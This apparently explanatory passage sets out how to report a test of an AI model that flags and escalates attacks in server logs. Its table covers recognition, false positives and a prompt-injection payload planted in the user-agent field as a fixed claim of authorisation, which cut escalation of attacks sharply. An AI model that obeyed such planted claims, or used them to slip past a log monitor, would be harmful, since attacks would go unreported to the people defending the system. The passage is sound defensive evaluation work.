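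The first line should identify the system exactly. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same questions before and after their account passed an OpenAI verification check in July 2026, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. They don't attribute the fall to the account, because the date and the provider's systems had also changed, but a reader given only the model's name could not have told the two runs apart.

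They also asked six of the models the questions without the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with the logs and 50.0% without them. A test that asks questions about a public incident should report the score without logs on its own line. That score doesn't apply to the shop, because its cases consist only of logs.

| Item | How to obtain it | Shop test |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Exact model version, prompt, tools, settings and account access | Full run record attached; 21 September 2026 |
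| Cases | Unit, counts, and number of separate attacks | Ten-minute windows; 50 attack (ten scripts, five runs each) and 950 benign |
| Labels | Version, and range of recognition under all defensible labels | Version 1.1; 78% to 82% |
| Missing answers | Unreadable, refused or absent replies | 0 of 1,000 |
| Recognition | Attacks called "attack" / all attacks | 40 / 50 = 80% (67–89%) |
| Recognition, allowing for groups | Same rate, with an interval based on separate attacks | 80% (56–93%, assuming *ρ* = 0.5) |
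| False positive rate | Benign cases called "attack" / all benign cases | 95 / 950 = 10% (8–12%) |
| Escalation given recognition | Recognised attacks escalated / recognised attacks | 36 / 40 = 90% (77–96%) |
| Escalation of attacks | Attacks escalated / all attacks | 36 / 50 = 72% (58–83%) |
| Escalation of benign cases | Benign cases escalated / all benign cases | 57 / 950 = 6% (5–8%) |
| Payload | Field, class, author and number of attempts | User agent; one fixed claim of authorisation; no adaptive search |
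| Resistance | Attacks escalated both clean and with payload / attacks escalated clean | 12 / 36 = 33% (20–50%) |
| Harmless-text control | Attacks escalated both clean and with harmless text / attacks escalated clean | 34 / 36 = 94% (82–98%) |
| Attacks escalated with payload | Attacks escalated with payload / all attacks | 13 / 50 = 26% (16–40%) |
| Benign cases escalated with payload | Benign cases escalated with payload / benign cases given a payload | 4 / 100 = 4% (2–10%) |
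| Simple baseline | Result of a keyword program on the same cases | Flags 20 of 50 attacks and 10 of 950 benign windows |
| Comparison with another system | Cases that only one of the two systems gets right, and McNemar's test | No second system tested |
| Daily workload | Benign escalation rate × benign cases per day | 0.06 × 144 = about 9 false escalations |
| Precision in use | Real escalations / all escalations, at a stated base rate | 1.2%, with one attack window a week |
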